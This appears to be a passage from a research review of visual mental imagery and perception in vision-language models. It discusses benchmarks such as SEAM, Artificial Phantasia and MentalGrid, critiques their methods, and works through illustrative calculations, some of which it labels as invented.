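Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, also place the gap after the encoder, but they explain the delay differently. In their view, image tokens already carry much of their meaning when they reach the language model, because an encoder has processed them. Word vectors start with little meaning and gain it from context, so the early layers mostly process the text and the model uses the image near the end.

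Shanbhag and colleagues mainly studied PaliGemma 3B, which has 18 layers, using 100 to 200 images per experiment. In one experiment, they copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Copying the text vectors changed the output drastically, with an average KL divergence of 34.23, while copying the image vectors gave only 0.20. They conclude that image vectors barely change on their way through the model. But the result would look the same if the last layers had stopped using the image tokens, as Ogata and Nakashima found in Gemma 4 12B when they added noise to late layers.

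In another experiment, they replaced some image tokens with the vectors of similar words, and the model then paid more attention to those positions. They take this as evidence that the model gives less attention to tokens that already carry a lot of meaning. But a word vector might stand out among image vectors for some other reason, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

They also switched off the attention heads that focus most on the image. With 20 heads off, the share of captions that another model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%. But the share of accurate answers to questions was 68% with all heads on, 72% with 5 or 10 off, and 68% with 20 off. This is some evidence against the claim that these heads retrieve what the model needs to answer.

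The two accounts conflict on one point. If image vectors hardly changed between layers, moving later ones to an earlier layer (back-patching) should make little difference, yet it raised accuracy in the experiments of Nikankin and colleagues. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the conflict. Shanbhag and colleagues also did not measure accuracy on matched picture and text questions, so their results don't show how much of the gap the delay causes. Back-patching provides stronger evidence about the gap because it was shown to change accuracy.

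### Chess, molecules, music and graphs

The main difference between a typed sum and a picture of the same sum is little more than whether the model has to read the characters from pixels. For this reason, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) object in *SEAM* to benchmarks that use screenshots of text. They chose four fields in which experts already use both a written notation and a picture. A chess position can be a board or a line of letters and digits, a molecule can be a diagram or a string of symbols, a tune can be sheet music or letters, and a network can be a drawing or a table of 0s and 1s. Standard software converts one into the other.

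The benchmark has 16 tasks with 200 four-option questions each. The 21 models reasoned in writing before they answered. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude-4.1-Opus:

| Field | GPT-5: text | GPT-5: picture | GPT-5: both | Claude: text | Claude: picture | Claude: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 73.4% | 80.6% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.3% | 94.5% | 85.1% | 94.6% |
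| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 76.4% | 58.1% | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Graphs | 79.1% | 68.4% | 99.9% | 97.4% | 39.4% | 93.6% |
| All | 80.4% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 82.7% | 57.8% | 81.4% |

The paper is from August 2025, so these figures say little about how large the gap is in current models.

On graph problems, Claude scores 18 points higher with text, and GPT-5 scores 29 points higher with pictures. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce with 800 questions, and a single ability that helps with both formats can't explain them. But GPT-5 got 99.9% when it had both formats, well above its score with either one. It can evidently solve these problems, so something other than difficulty may have lowered its score on the text-only questions. Even without this complication, the results would only distinguish reading a notation from reading a picture, and wouldn't be evidence about imagery.

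Tang and colleagues also checked how often a model chose the same option in both formats. For GPT-5 the figure was 62.7%. If its successes and errors in the two formats were unrelated, we would expect:

0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) / 3 ≈ 0.53

The first term covers cases where both answers are right, and the second covers cases where both answers are the same one of the three wrong options. With these accuracies, agreement could have been as high as 83%, so GPT-5's agreement is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. Some questions are also hard in any format, which would raise agreement above 53% even if the model handled the two formats separately.

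Text versions have perception problems of their own. Language models split text into chunks called tokens, and Tang and colleagues found that these often don't match the meaningful units of chemical strings. In chess notation, two neighbouring pawns, "PP", often become one token. But when the researchers forced Qwen2.5-VL 72B to read each piece as a separate token, its chess score barely moved, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the benefit of better tokens was offset by the model's unfamiliarity with them. Because a model can also misread typed problems, a text score is an imperfect measure of how well it reasons once it has the content.

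### Turning the picture into a word

A model may also solve the picture version by turning it into text. If it labels each object "banana" or "cup" and then counts the labels, its picture score depends mostly on naming and language.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of images. One point in the first image was labeled "REF", and the model had to pick the matching point from four in the second. Some points had obvious names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. With written reasoning, Qwen3-VL 8B correctly matched 65.3% of the points with obvious names and 47.9% of the others.

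To test whether points without names are just harder to see, the researchers also picked the option whose internal vectors were most similar to those of the reference point, without asking the model for an answer. This method was correct for 68.6% of named points and 61.6% of nameless ones, so the nameless points were a little harder, but not by enough to explain the drop in the accuracy of the model's answers.

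The contrast was sharper with drawn shapes. Qwen3-VL 2B matched random squiggles correctly 29.0% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while comparing its vectors gave the correct match 74.2% of the time. When asked to reason in writing, the 8B model fell from 57.1% to 37.7% on squiggles, apparently because its descriptions didn't fit them. With familiar shapes such as stars and circles, it got nearly everything right with or without written reasoning.

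The best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the shapes the same and changed only whether they had names. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 2B to name individual squiggles, without training it to compare them across images. Accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 62.8% when the names were random strings, 70.2% when they were human names, and 86.0% when they were ordinary words such as "cup". After training, the model's written reasoning took the form "REF is a brick and Choice D is a brick". Training on names could also have made the model's vectors for the squiggles more distinct, but that alone wouldn't obviously explain why the kind of name mattered so much.

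After training directly on matching squiggles, the same model reached 98.7% on new squiggles and 99.4% on simple mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. The model can therefore learn to compare shapes without names, but its original training hadn't taught it to do so.

This problem affects matched-format tests in general, because their designers can only use content they can also write down. Nearly all such content has names or a notation, so the shortcut works on it. A model could score as well on the pictures as on the text and still be poor at using visual detail that has no name. A low score on nameless shapes doesn't show that the encoder failed either, since the model's own vectors often contain enough information to find the match.

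### Adding a picture to a question about a word

Some tests give a model text alone and then the same text with a picture. If the score drops, the model may have misread the picture or only been distracted by it.

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how easily a word evokes a mental image, from 1 to 7, and how concrete the word is, then compared the answers with published ratings by people. Each word came with no picture, a blank white picture, random noise, a picture found by searching for the word, or a picture meant for another word. The table gives the typical size of the error (root mean square error) in scale points for three of the five vision-language models.

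| Words and picture | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to picture, no image | 1.66 | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| Hard to picture, blank image | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Hard to picture, real image | 2.67 | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| Easy to picture, no image | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Easy to picture, blank image | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| Easy to picture, real image | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.17 |

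For words that are hard to picture, adding a real image made the ratings of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL much less accurate. The models tended to rate a word as easier to imagine when a picture was present, and people do this too, but less. Fifty participants rated 500 of the words with either a blank image or a real one. For the hard-to-picture words, their error rose from 1.24 with the blank image to 1.43 with the real one, while Gemma 3's rose from 1.58 to 2.65 on the same words.

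Image search doesn't work well for abstract words, so poor matches could have caused some of this. But when most annotators judged an image unrelated or misleading, people's ratings rose by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.83 for Gemma 3 and 1.65 for Pixtral. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant reduced its errors on hard-to-picture words but made its concreteness ratings of concrete words worse.

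These ratings don't test whether a model has imagery, even though the questions mention mental images. A model can learn from text that people find "justice" harder to picture than "apple". Qwen2.5, which has no vision, came closer to the human imagery ratings (error 1.28) than Qwen2.5-VL did without a picture (error 1.39).

A blank image isn't a neutral control either. It cut Pixtral's error on hard-to-picture words by more than half, but mostly by lowering the model's ratings in general, which increased its error on easy-to-picture words. Researchers who add a blank image to the text version of a test, so that both versions contain an image, should also run the text alone.

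## Imagery tasks given only in words

An imagery test needs a question whose answer isn't in the text and depends on how something would look. Counting the trees in a typed list doesn't qualify, because it takes no imagery. Psychologists have asked people suitable questions for decades, and one of the best known starts by having them imagine a capital D.

### An umbrella made of two letters

Imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the middle of its bottom edge. What does the result look like?

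Rotating an upright D a quarter turn to the left moves its straight edge to the bottom and its curve to the top, making a dome with a flat base. The J hangs from the middle of the base, with its hook at the lower end, so the figure looks like an umbrella. Someone who turns the D the wrong way gets a bowl on a hooked stem.

Arithmetic leads to the same figure. Put the ends of the D's straight edge at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and let the curve reach furthest right at (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x):

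(0, 0) → (0, 0)

(0, 2) → (−2, 0)

(1, 1) → (−1, 1)

The edge is now horizontal, and the top of the curve is directly above the midpoint of the edge, (−1, 0), where the J begins. The solver still has to recognise a dome on a hooked stick as an umbrella, but doesn't need a picture to work out where the parts go.

The item comes from Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989). Their paper, *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, responded to Chambers and Reisberg, who had found that people who imagine an ambiguous figure, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, can't switch from one reading to the other. One possible reason was that mental images contain too little information about shape to support a new reading. Finke and colleagues found that people can reinterpret imagined figures if they build them from parts or transform them. In *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*,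 Slezak later questioned their methods.

This exchange grew out of the old dispute over whether mental imagery is picture-like or consists of propositions, sentence-like statements such as "the flat edge is at the bottom". The umbrella task seemed to support the picture-like view, because people discover the umbrella only after putting the parts together.

### Sixty items for people and models

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 60 such items to people and language models. They took 12 from Finke and colleagues and wrote 48 new ones, which are very unlikely to be in the models' training data. The instructions for one new item are to put two capital Bs side by side, mirror the left one, lay the two vertical lines over each other and add a small v on top, which makes a butterfly. In another, an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D form a computer mouse.

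One hundred people did 15 items each. They listened to recorded instructions, so that printed letters wouldn't influence the shapes they imagined. They could replay them but were not supposed to draw.

Many of the figures have more than one reasonable name. Three circles above a v could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. McCarty and Morales therefore drew each finished figure and asked 376 other people how well it represented each answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These graders gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so the researchers, who knew the intended answers, also rated every answer, and their ratings make up half of each score.

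| Who did the task | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly beat the human average. The lead of o3 is less certain because its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that McCarty and Morales set to allow for multiple comparisons. They still count it among the models that outperformed people. None of the four open models, which included DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, reached the human average. The newest model in the table dates from November 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

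The comparison also favours the models in one way, because the instructions were available to them as text and the best ones could write pages of notes before answering, while people had to keep the figure in their heads. People gave 54 answers that amounted to "I don't know", and the models gave none.

People and models can have similar average scores but make different mistakes. McCarty and Morales (2026), in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, report that the mistakes differed radically on a large share of the items. The models agreed with each other more than people did, but graders often ranked individual human answers higher. Both people and models sometimes got the intermediate steps wrong. For example, a balloon with a string and a bow can turn into a stick person if the proportions are off.

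### Writing more and drawing each step

GPT-5 scored higher when it reasoned more before answering, rising from 2.04 with minimal reasoning effort to 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. The gap between high and medium could be due to chance, but the gaps between high and the two lower settings are too large for that. This suggests that GPT-5 does much of the rotating and attaching in its written reasoning. But writing more also gives a model more computation of every kind, so the result doesn't prove that the representation is verbal.

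In another version of the task, the model had to draw the first shape and then modify the drawing at each step. McCarty and Morales thought this might help, especially if the task requires pictures, but o3's score fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it worked with OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-1. GPT-4.1's score went from 2.12 to 1.93 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 1.91 to 2.04, but both changes could be due to chance.

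Image generators often combine parts incorrectly, so the drop doesn't show that pictures are useless for the task. If GPT-image-1 mirrors the wrong B, o3 may read the drawing perfectly and still miss the butterfly. It may also misread a correct drawing. The score alone can't distinguish these cases. It is also only one of several results on whether generated images help models reason.

### Three explanations

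McCarty and Morales consider three ways in which a model could solve the items.

The model might reason purely in propositions and know what letters look like only from text. If so, a model never trained on images should be able to succeed.

Alternatively, the model might reason in propositions but draw on what it learned from images in training. For instance, it could associate "dome on a hooked stick" with "umbrella" even if that link isn't stated in any text. If so, a model with visual training should do better than a similar model without it, even though the task includes no pictures.

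The remaining possibility is that the model builds and transforms something picture-like. If so, it would have to be good at composing images from parts, and we might expect that drawing each step would help.

McCarty and Morales think the pictorial explanation is unlikely, because models often fail to compose images correctly. This argument is reasonable but not strong, because o3 drew with a separate tool, and images from a poor tool are weak evidence of what o3's own vectors contain.

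The best support for the purely propositional explanation would be a text-only model that outscored people, but all the models that did so accept images. Qwen 3, which doesn't, had the lowest score of all. Qwen 3 VL, which does, scored 0.41 points higher, as the second explanation predicts, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.109), and the two models may differ in more than their visual training.

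McCarty and Morales conclude that the task doesn't require pictures, because the best models probably solve it by manipulating language. This assumes that the models have no inner pictures, which is doubtful because the study didn't examine their internal vectors. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that telling a vision-language model to imagine an object shifts its vectors towards the direction for that object, but that direction need not be a picture. Removing visual directions while a model reasons about text would test more directly whether it relies on them.

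*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) reports that, in a related task, some text-only models write plans for pictures whose structure survives when an image generator draws them. This is evidence about planning in words, and the paper explicitly doesn't count it as evidence of private mental imagery.

### People who report no mental images

Between 1% and 4% of people report no visual imagery (aphantasia). If the umbrella task required conscious mental pictures, they should fail it. One participant in McCarty and Morales's study gave the lowest possible rating on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, the same type on which the architect PL518 scored 18 after his stroke. This participant had the fifth-highest score on the task of the 100 participants. Of the seven who reported the most vivid imagery, four ranked 77th or lower. Overall, vividness didn't predict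 performance (r = −0.17, p = 0.094).

One participant is very little evidence, but larger studies support the same conclusion. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) describes an experiment in which people with aphantasia judged whether two 3D shapes were rotations of each other. They were as accurate as other people, although those who reported no imagery at all were slower.

People with aphantasia may have used words instead of imagery. Phillips cites a patient, MX, who did worse on a spatial task when he had to keep saying "the" aloud, but not when he had to tap a pattern. Most people show the opposite, so MX may have relied on inner speech. But words don't seem to explain every case. In another experiment, people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second, then a second image that masked it, and reported the patch's tilt nine seconds later. The researchers designed the task to prevent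 people from putting the tilt into words, and people with aphantasia still did as well as the others.

Phillips, who says he has aphantasia, argues that people with aphantasia lack object imagery but not spatial imagery. Object imagery represents how things look, such as the colour of a sunrise or a friend's face. Spatial imagery represents where things are, how they are oriented and how they move. Standard questionnaires are mostly about object imagery, while rotation tasks depend mostly on spatial imagery.

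A double dissociation in patients with brain damage provides some support for the division between visual and spatial imagery. *Visual and Spatial Mental Imagery* (Farah, Hammond and colleagues, 1987) argued that the two are separable systems. Phillips describes a patient who could rotate shapes and scan imagined maps normally but did badly on questions about colours, sizes and animals' tails. Another patient had good object imagery but severely impaired spatial imagery.

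Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, object that it is unclear what spatial imagery contains. They suggest that spatial reasoning and conscious visual experience draw on the same detailed perceptual representations, which people with aphantasia have but aren't aware of. If so, good performance by someone with aphantasia isn't evidence that a coarse spatial sketch is enough for the task.

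If Phillips is right, a high score on the umbrella task is mainly evidence of a model's spatial abilities. Object imagery is harder to test in words, because models have read so much about how things look. For example, a person may need to picture a beaver to say whether its tail is flat or bushy, but a model may know the answer from having read it many times.

Inspired by aphantasia, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, a workspace that stores spatial information without images. For each object, the workspace holds five numbers for position, orientation and size, and 32 more for shape. The model reads a description, fills in the workspace, and then answers from the workspace alone, because it can no longer access the earlier text.

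The model correctly answered all 200 problems, each of which gave only relative positions and asked about a relation the text didn't state. Replacing the stored numbers with zeros or random values reduced its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance for a yes/no question.

This shows that a language model can answer spatial questions from a representation that isn't a picture, but not that ordinary models do so. We should also expect the drop to chance from the design, since a model that has no access to the text has nothing else to answer from. The workspace would probably not produce the umbrella from two letters. It forms new shapes by blending about 50 basic outlines, and it can't make a heart or a spoon because neither is among them.

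### The figures that no model saw

McCarty and Morales showed the finished figures to the graders but never to the models, so their study has an imagery test without a matching perception test. It establishes that some models can name a figure they have never received as an image, but it can't show a dissociation between imagery and perception, because we don't know how well these models would have named the same figures on sight.

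The drawing version doesn't fill this gap, because the models looked at generated images, which could be wrong, rather than the figures the graders saw.

The missing condition would be cheap to run, because the drawings already exist. Researchers would show each finished figure to the same models, ask what it looks like, allow the same amount of reasoning and grade the answers in the same way. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

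| Imagined figures | Shown figures | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.8 | The model recognises the figures but sometimes builds them incorrectly |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | The model builds the figures but has trouble seeing them |
| 3.5 | 3.5, with the same items wrong | Some figures are hard to name in either form |

A gap like those in the first two rows could still arise because one version is harder, so researchers would also need two models that each outscore the other on one version.

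The instructions also name the letters, while the drawing shows only the result, so a model might guess "umbrella" from the D and the J without rotating the letter correctly. Researchers could add a third version that describes the finished figure, such as "a dome with a flat base and a hooked line hanging from its middle". If a model can name the object from this description but fails when it has to carry out the steps, its problem is with the transformation rather than with recognising the result.

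People should also do the version that shows the drawing. The graders only judged answers given by others, so we don't know how often a person who sees the drawing would come up with a good name for it.

### An imagined object in a real picture

In some tests, the model must imagine something added to a scene it can see. Tran, Khemlani and Trafton (2025), in *Vision language models have difficulty recognizing virtual objects*, used 4,032 computer-generated pictures of two objects on a table. If one object was a cupcake, the prompt might tell the model to imagine a banana next to it and then list the items on the table. The answer counted as correct only if it included all three objects.

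The researchers used seven wordings (such as "imagine", "suppose" and "pretend"), present and past tense, and either "what items" or "what three items". This makes 4,032 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 112,896 questions. Idefics2 answered 63% of them correctly, Llama 3.2 57%, and InstructBLIP 22%. All three are small by current standards, with 7 to 11 billion parameters.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble keeping track of objects they are told to imagine. But accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 62% with "what three items" and 32% without the number. The picture was the same in both cases, so the encoder can't be responsible for the 30-point gap. The models may have taken the question literally, since naming two items is a sensible answer to what items "are" on the table. Accuracy was higher with the past-tense version (51% against 44%), which asked more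 clearly what items "would be" there.

Tran and colleagues chose models that could identify the objects, but they don't report how often the models could list the two visible objects in these pictures when they had nothing to imagine. If Idefics2 could do this only 65% of the time, a failure of imagination would explain almost none of the errors behind its 63% score. They also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would score 100%.

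A correct answer doesn't require imagery either. The prompt names the banana and the cupcake, so the model only has to copy two words and name one more object from the picture. The answer to a better question would depend on where the imagined object is. If the picture shows a mug to the right of the cupcake, researchers could ask the model to imagine a banana just to the left of the cupcake and say whether the banana is left or right of the mug. They could then ask the same question about a picture that contains all three objects.

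### Asking models how vivid their images are

*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compares people and models on questionnaires instead of tasks. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. One questionnaire asks how vividly a person can picture 32 details, such as a rising sun, from eight scenes. The other has 21 prompts covering seven kinds of experience, including sounds, smells and emotions. People in Florida, Poland and London completed 2,743 questionnaires in total.

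Six versions of Gemma 3 and Llama models answered as invented people. The researchers combined 200 short character descriptions with five instructions about imagery, ranging from no mental images to extremely vivid ones. This produced 1,000 sets of answers per model, from which they selected 600 to resemble the spread of human scores.

They then linked the questionnaire items into a network. Two items have a strong link if people who rate one as vivid also tend to rate the other as vivid, after accounting for the remaining items. The researchers could then check whether different groups have the same central items and the same clusters.

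The networks were fairly similar across groups of people. The centrality of each item, measured by the sum of its links, had a correlation of about 0.60 between Florida and Poland on one questionnaire and 0.43 between Florida and London on the other. The median correlation between models and people was only 0.13 on the first questionnaire and 0.09 on the second. The paper also reports higher median correlations among people, 0.66 and 0.76, but these include comparisons between samples that share participants.

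The clusters differed too. When the models rated each item without seeing their earlier answers, five of the six put all 32 visual items into a single cluster, while the human networks had four to six. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between clusters and 0 is chance, human groups scored 0.27 to 0.40 on the visual questionnaire. One Gemma 3 model scored 0.30 when it could see its earlier answers, which is within the human range, although the paper says all models remained below that range.

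Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that people's ratings reflect memories from lived experience, which models lack. The way they created the invented people could also explain part of the result. Total scores on the visual questionnaire range from 32 to 160. Invented people assigned no imagery averaged 43, while those assigned very vivid imagery averaged 141. Mixing such extreme roles makes all the ratings rise and fall together, which could push the items into one cluster.

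As with the word ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected, even a perfect match with people wouldn't show that a model has imagery. A mismatch also wouldn't show that the model would fail an imagery test, because even among people, vividness ratings didn't predict who did well on the umbrella items.

Ranjan and Odegaard also say that they tested no multimodal models and that visual training might close the gap. But four of the six models they tested were versions of Gemma 3, which accepts images, so their results are some evidence that visual training alone doesn't produce the human pattern, at least when the questions are asked only in words.

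## Seeing a scene compared with predicting how it changes

The umbrella study had no matching perception test, because the models never saw the finished figures. A staged test includes one: the model sees a scene and answers a question about what is there, then predicts what the scene will look like after a move, a turn or a fold. If it misreads the scene, a wrong prediction is expected. If it reads the scene correctly but still predicts wrongly, the error probably arose after perception, though how probable this is depends on what the perception question covered.

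### Two questions about one scene

Here is an invented example. A model sees 100 photographs of a tray, taken from above. Lines divide the tray into 64 squares, and a key lies on one of them. We ask which quarter of the tray the key is in, with four options, and then which square it will be on after the tray makes a quarter turn to the right, with no options. The model gets the perception question right on 80 trays. It predicts the new square correctly on 55% of those 80 trays and on 5% of the other 20, so its overall prediction score is:

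0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.44 + 0.01 = 0.45

The overall scores, 80% for perception and 45% for prediction, show only that prediction is harder for the model. The conditional score of 55% helps explain why. Of the 55 wrong predictions, 36 came from trays where the model had answered the perception question correctly. If better vision raised prediction accuracy on the 20 trays it got wrong in perception to the 55% it scored on the other 80, its overall prediction score would rise from 45% to 55%. So poor perception seems to account for about 10 points of the model's lost accuracy, and something else for the remaining 45.

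This assumes that the 20 trays would be no harder than the rest once the model saw them properly, which is often false. A tray cluttered with other objects may be harder both to see and to turn. Suppose that even with perfect vision the model would get only 25% of the 20 trays right. Its score would then rise to 49%, so the conditional score of 55% would be too high an estimate.

Lucky guesses bias the score in the other direction. A model that locates the key on 73 trays and guesses on the other 27 will also get about 80 perception questions right. Its prediction accuracy on the trays where it located the key would be closer to 60% than 55%.

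The perception question is also too coarse, because a model can identify which quarter the key is in without identifying the square, and then even a perfect rotation won't give the right answer. The question needs to cover every detail that the prediction depends on.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving the model a correct description, such as "the key is in the third column from the left, second row from the bottom". The model then doesn't have to read the position from the picture, even on the difficult trays. If the prediction score rises from 45% to 60%, mistakes in reading the position had lowered the score by up to 15 points. The remaining errors must come from working out the turn or stating the result.

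The 15 points are an upper limit because row and column numbers also make the turn easier to calculate. A useful control is to give the model its own written answer about the position instead of the correct one, which adds the same kind of text but no new information.

### Whether correct perception leads to correct predictions

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, built a benchmark around two stages, perception and prediction. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the world that can be used to predict what happens next. Their perception questions cover space, time, motion, quantity and visual features such as colour. Their prediction questions cover single events (an object drops, a car turns left), chains of actions, and combined events, such as two balls hitting a third at the same time.

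In the main set of models, Qwen2-VL 72B had the best average on both stages, with 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Newer models, tested on 100 questions per task, did better on some predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 correctly predicted the result of a car's movement 81–85% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 98% for people. But none of the newer models scored above 70% at working out a top view from a front and a side view, which people can do more than 90% of the time.

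Many of the perception and prediction questions use different scenes, so comparing the two averages isn't a staged test. For collisions, sliding and dropping, however, Gao and colleagues also asked whether anything was moving in the scenes used for prediction, and what colour and shape it was. They kept the scenes for which all the models answered these perception questions correctly, about 70% of the total, and compared prediction accuracy on these with accuracy on the full set.

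| Change in accuracy after filtering (points) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1.09 | −0.52 | −0.62 | +0.36 |
| Sliding | +1.67 | +4.02 | +1.36 | +1.15 |
| Dropping | +3.55 | +1.50 | +1.94 | +2.95 |

They conclude that poor perception isn't the only cause of the errors and that the models lack basic physical knowledge. But the changes look smaller than they are, because the kept scenes make up most of the full set. If A is accuracy and the filter kept 70% of the scenes for each type of event:

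A_all = 0.7 × A_kept + 0.3 × A_removed

A_kept − A_removed = (A_kept − A_all) / 0.3

The difference between kept and removed scenes is therefore 3.55 / 0.3, or about 12 points, for GPT-4o on dropping, and about 13 points for Gemini 1.5 on sliding. These differences aren't negligible, but there is still little or no benefit for collisions.

A more serious problem is that the filter checked colour and shape but not position, direction or speed, which determine where a ball ends up after a collision. Elsewhere in the benchmark, almost all the models were close to chance at identifying the path of a moving object. So in many of the scenes that passed the filter, the models may have made perceptual errors that would ruin a prediction.

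The answer options can also cause errors. The model chooses the next state from several pictures, and the researchers designed the wrong ones to resemble the right one. A model could predict the outcome correctly and then fail to tell the pictures apart. Researchers could check for this by showing the model the true outcome and asking which option matches it.

Perceptual errors can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. For example, models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. Gao and colleagues measure such effects by how far accuracy varies, on average, when only one property changes:

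s-RE = average of |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

Here pᵢ is the accuracy for one value of the property, such as red, and p̄ is the average over all values. With invented accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for counting red, blue and green objects, this gives (0.125 + 0 + 0.125) / 3, or about 8%. The measured effect of colour on counting ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. If a model misjudges a ball's speed because of the ball's colour, its prediction will also be wrong, and the error will look like a failure of physical reasoning.

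### Following moves through a room

*From Perception to Simulation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents MentalGrid, a benchmark that comes closer to a matched design because all its questions are about the same 349 simulated indoor scenes. The model receives one or more photographs taken from a single spot. Static questions are about distances and directions in the scene as shown. For final-state questions, the model also receives a written list of up to ten moves and has to work out the result. Process questions are about what happened during the moves.

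To see why the process matters, imagine that you are at (0, 0) facing north, with a plant at (3, 4), which is 5 metres away. The plant moves 3 metres west, then you turn left and walk 3 metres forward:

- The plant moves to (3, 4) + 3 × (−1, 0) = (0, 4), so the distance is 4.
- Your heading changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and the distance is still 4.
- You move to (0, 0) + 3 × (−1, 0) = (−3, 0), so the distance is 5.

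The final distance equals the initial one, so a model that ignored every move would still get the final distance right. The model would fail a process question about how the distance changes at each step (−1, 0 and +1).

| Who answered | Static | Final state | Process | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People* | 71.8% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 64.0% | 65.4% | 47.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5* | 53.6% | 38.4% | 59.7% | 50.6% |
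| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 32.3% | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 40.9% | 41.2% | 25.6% | 36.2% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.0% | 29.6% | 22.4% | 27.9% |

The rows with an asterisk come from a smaller set with 50 questions of each kind. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 58.93%, about 16 points below people. The moves added no visible difficulty for people.

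Most open models did best on static questions and worst on process questions. Li and colleagues say that proprietary models such as Gemini 3 Flash are more consistent, but few of them are. GPT-4o's score fell by almost half between static and process questions. Even Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent on the smaller set, where it scored 60.0%, 52.0% and 51.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 also show a crossover, with Gemini ahead by 27 points on final states but behind by 12 on process. But with 50 questions, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 12-point gap could easily be chance.

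To remove the perceptual burden, Li and colleagues replaced the photographs with either an overhead map or a text file listing every object's coordinates. They tested two small models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy rose substantially on static questions. On questions about final states, it rose modestly when there were few moves, but the gain shrank as the list of moves got longer and eventually disappeared. This suggests that perception limits performance on short lists and difficulty tracking many moves limits it on long ones.

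Accuracy on process questions stayed low even with coordinates and few moves, which the researchers take as a sign that the models can hardly follow a process. That inference is doubtful for the 3B model, which got only 3.5 to 7.8% of the multiple-choice process questions right with photographs, when guessing among five options would give 20%. A model that far below chance is probably often failing to give a valid answer, which would be a failure of report. The 7B model is better evidence because it scored about 23% on process questions with photographs, and it led to similar conclusions.

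When a scene had more than 20 objects, the 3B model's accuracy fell sharply on static questions and less on the other questions. Li and colleagues infer that factors beyond perception limit simulation, but the model's scores on the other questions were already so low that they had little room to fall.

The researchers then trained the 3B model on about 16,000 questions, and its average score rose from 12.5% to 46.4%. The first two of the three training stages changed only the language model and kept the vision encoder and projector frozen. Those stages account for most of the gain, since leaving out the last one lowered performance by only about 3%.

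After training, accuracy on static questions rose from 17.1% to 39.4% on scenes from collections left out of training. Part of this gain may come from learning to answer in the right format, but it also suggests that the encoder was already providing useful layout information that the language model had not been using.

### When the model can't read the picture

Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperphantasia*, created four kinds of puzzles in which a model has to complete a picture in its head. In one, the picture shows numbered dots and the prompt lists which dots to connect. The lines form digits like those on a digital clock. The other puzzles are to name an object from dots along its outline, to find the corner that a partly erased side of a triangle leads to, and to predict where a thrown ball will land. These are the scores at the easiest level:

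| Who answered | Digits | Outline | Triangle | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 99% | 42% | 30% |
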